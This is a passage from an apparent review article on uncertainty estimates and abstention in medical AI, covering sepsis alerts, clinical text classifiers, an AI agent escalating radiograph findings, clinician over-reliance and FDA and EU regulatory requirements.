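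A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, and one was later feasible in the same departments for a different AI tool. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes randomising 66 doctors to receive either AI feedback or the usual feedback on their sepsis care.

The San Diego study also tested the alert as a whole. Alerts appeared only for scores above the threshold, so nurses apparently received no message about indeterminate cases. The results therefore do not show whether telling staff that a prediction is uncertain helps patients.

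In a newer version, described in Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues' *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), a language model searches the patient's notes when the risk score is uncertain (between 0.5 and 0.75). It looks for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Higher scores trigger an alarm directly.

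In a prospective test on 754 emergency visits, both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25% to 58%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from one every 1.5 hours to one every six hours. "High uncertainty" here means only a score near the alarm threshold, so the improvement did not require a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Abstaining on medical texts

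Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, compared ways of choosing which cases a transformer should decline. They used hospital notes to predict death, outpatient records from a European city to predict diagnoses, and discharge notes to assign medical codes, as well as five datasets on depression and anxiety. The table uses the same scale as the RAUQ results, from 0 (random) to 1 (best possible), with up to half the cases declined.

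| Task | Highest predicted probability | Variance over dropout runs | Distance from training data | Distance and probability combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Medical codes | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Depression, from essays | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Anxiety, from descriptions | −0.29 | −0.16 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

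No method was best on every task, and some did worse than chance. A hospital therefore has to test methods on its own task rather than choose one from published averages. The combined method was fairly dependable on the three larger tasks. On the small anxiety dataset, the margins of error were too wide to show that any method helped.

At least one other number in the study looks wrong. For deaths, the paper reports a score of −0.27 for entropy and 0.38 for the highest probability, although these two measures rank patients identically when there are only two outcomes.

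The team also let the model decline individual medical codes instead of the whole document. This raised accuracy considerably. F1 improved when the model declined about 10% of the codes but dropped when it declined many more, because it then discarded too many correct ones.

*MedBayes-Lite*, whose attention component was switched off in every test, shows that a fixed confidence threshold can reduce errors by leaving most questions to a human. On a set of medical exam questions, with a threshold of 0.7, the unmodified model answered 541 of every 1,000, 309 correctly and 232 incorrectly. With *MedBayes-Lite*, it answered 100, 82 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and left the other 900 for a human. The area under the risk–coverage curve was slightly worse (0.392 instead of 0.376), so the method made the model more cautious without improving its choice of which questions to decline.

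*MedBayes-Lite* describes its results on a second, unfamiliar exam as its strongest. On that exam, the unmodified model made confident errors on about 21% of high-severity questions, and *MedBayes-Lite* reduced this to 0.2%. But at the 0.7 threshold it answered only about 25 of the 973 questions (2.6%) and got roughly half of those right. Corrupting vital signs and other numbers in the questions also left its confidence almost unchanged, which is worrying for decisions about drug doses.

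### Giving uncertainty to an AI agent

A referral also depends on whether the recipient can use the uncertainty estimate. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an AI agent in place of a clinician. A vision transformer trained on 137,593 chest radiographs predicted whether each of eight findings was present, and its uncertainty was estimated from 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Adding the uncertainty to the prediction raised the AUROC for detecting the model's errors from 0.74 to 0.77.

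The agent then decided for each finding whether to accept the result or escalate it, for example to a radiologist. Across 500 cases, Hauke and colleagues gave it either the raw prediction and uncertainty or a simple flag for a high risk of error. The agent caught 63% of the model's errors with the raw numbers and 79% with a flag computed from them. A flag based on the prediction alone also raised the share by 11 percentage points, so much of the benefit came from the format.

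Among the half of findings with the highest uncertainty, the flag reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to 2.7%. The agent also escalated 84% of these findings instead of 66%. Randomly cutting the share it accepted from 34% to 16% would alone have lowered misdiagnoses to about 4%, so most of the improvement came from sending more findings to humans, and a smaller part from choosing better which ones to send.

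### How clinicians respond

There is little direct evidence on whether uncertainty estimates help clinicians who work with AI. Hauke and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that this question remains largely unstudied. The 2021 COMPOSER paper cites an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped users notice and correct a model's mistakes.

The San Diego deployment provides some evidence on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unacknowledged, and their responses stayed consistent over five months. In over half of cases, they chose to notify a doctor immediately. Earlier tests suggest that only about one alert in five was correct, so the small number of alerts may have mattered more than their accuracy. This cannot be confirmed because the study had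 no noisier system for comparison.

The opposite risk is that doctors rely too much on referrals. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose doctors who check everyone catch half of the 100 errors, leaving 50. After the hospital introduces referrals, they catch every error among the 200 referred patients but stop checking the others. If the referrals contain 60 errors, 40 remain, a small improvement. If the referrals are no better than random, 80 remain, which is worse than having no referrals. This risk matters because the disagreement signals in intensive care were so weak among patients with similar predicted risks.

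Doctors may also expect a model to be uncertain about the same cases as a colleague would be. Manzo and Ive found only a modest correlation between a language model's uncertainty about fluid in the lungs and the uncertainty expressed in radiology reports. They measured the uncertainty in the reports with two rule-based programs instead of asking doctors, so the true agreement could be higher or lower.

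### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers user interfaces, labelling, validation and monitoring, but it is a draft of nonbinding guidance, in which "should" means recommended, not required. It therefore cannot oblige a manufacturer to display uncertainty for each prediction. The final version is on the FDA's lower-priority "B-list" of planned documents.

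The FDA can set binding rules for a type of device through special controls. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports a final order on software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The order's controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, but the FDA has not clarified which decisions are time-critical. A sepsis alarm would probably qualify as time-critical. Showing clinicians an attention heat map might not satisfy the condition, since it does not reliably show what drove a prediction.

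The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, though these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard their output. Neither article explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.
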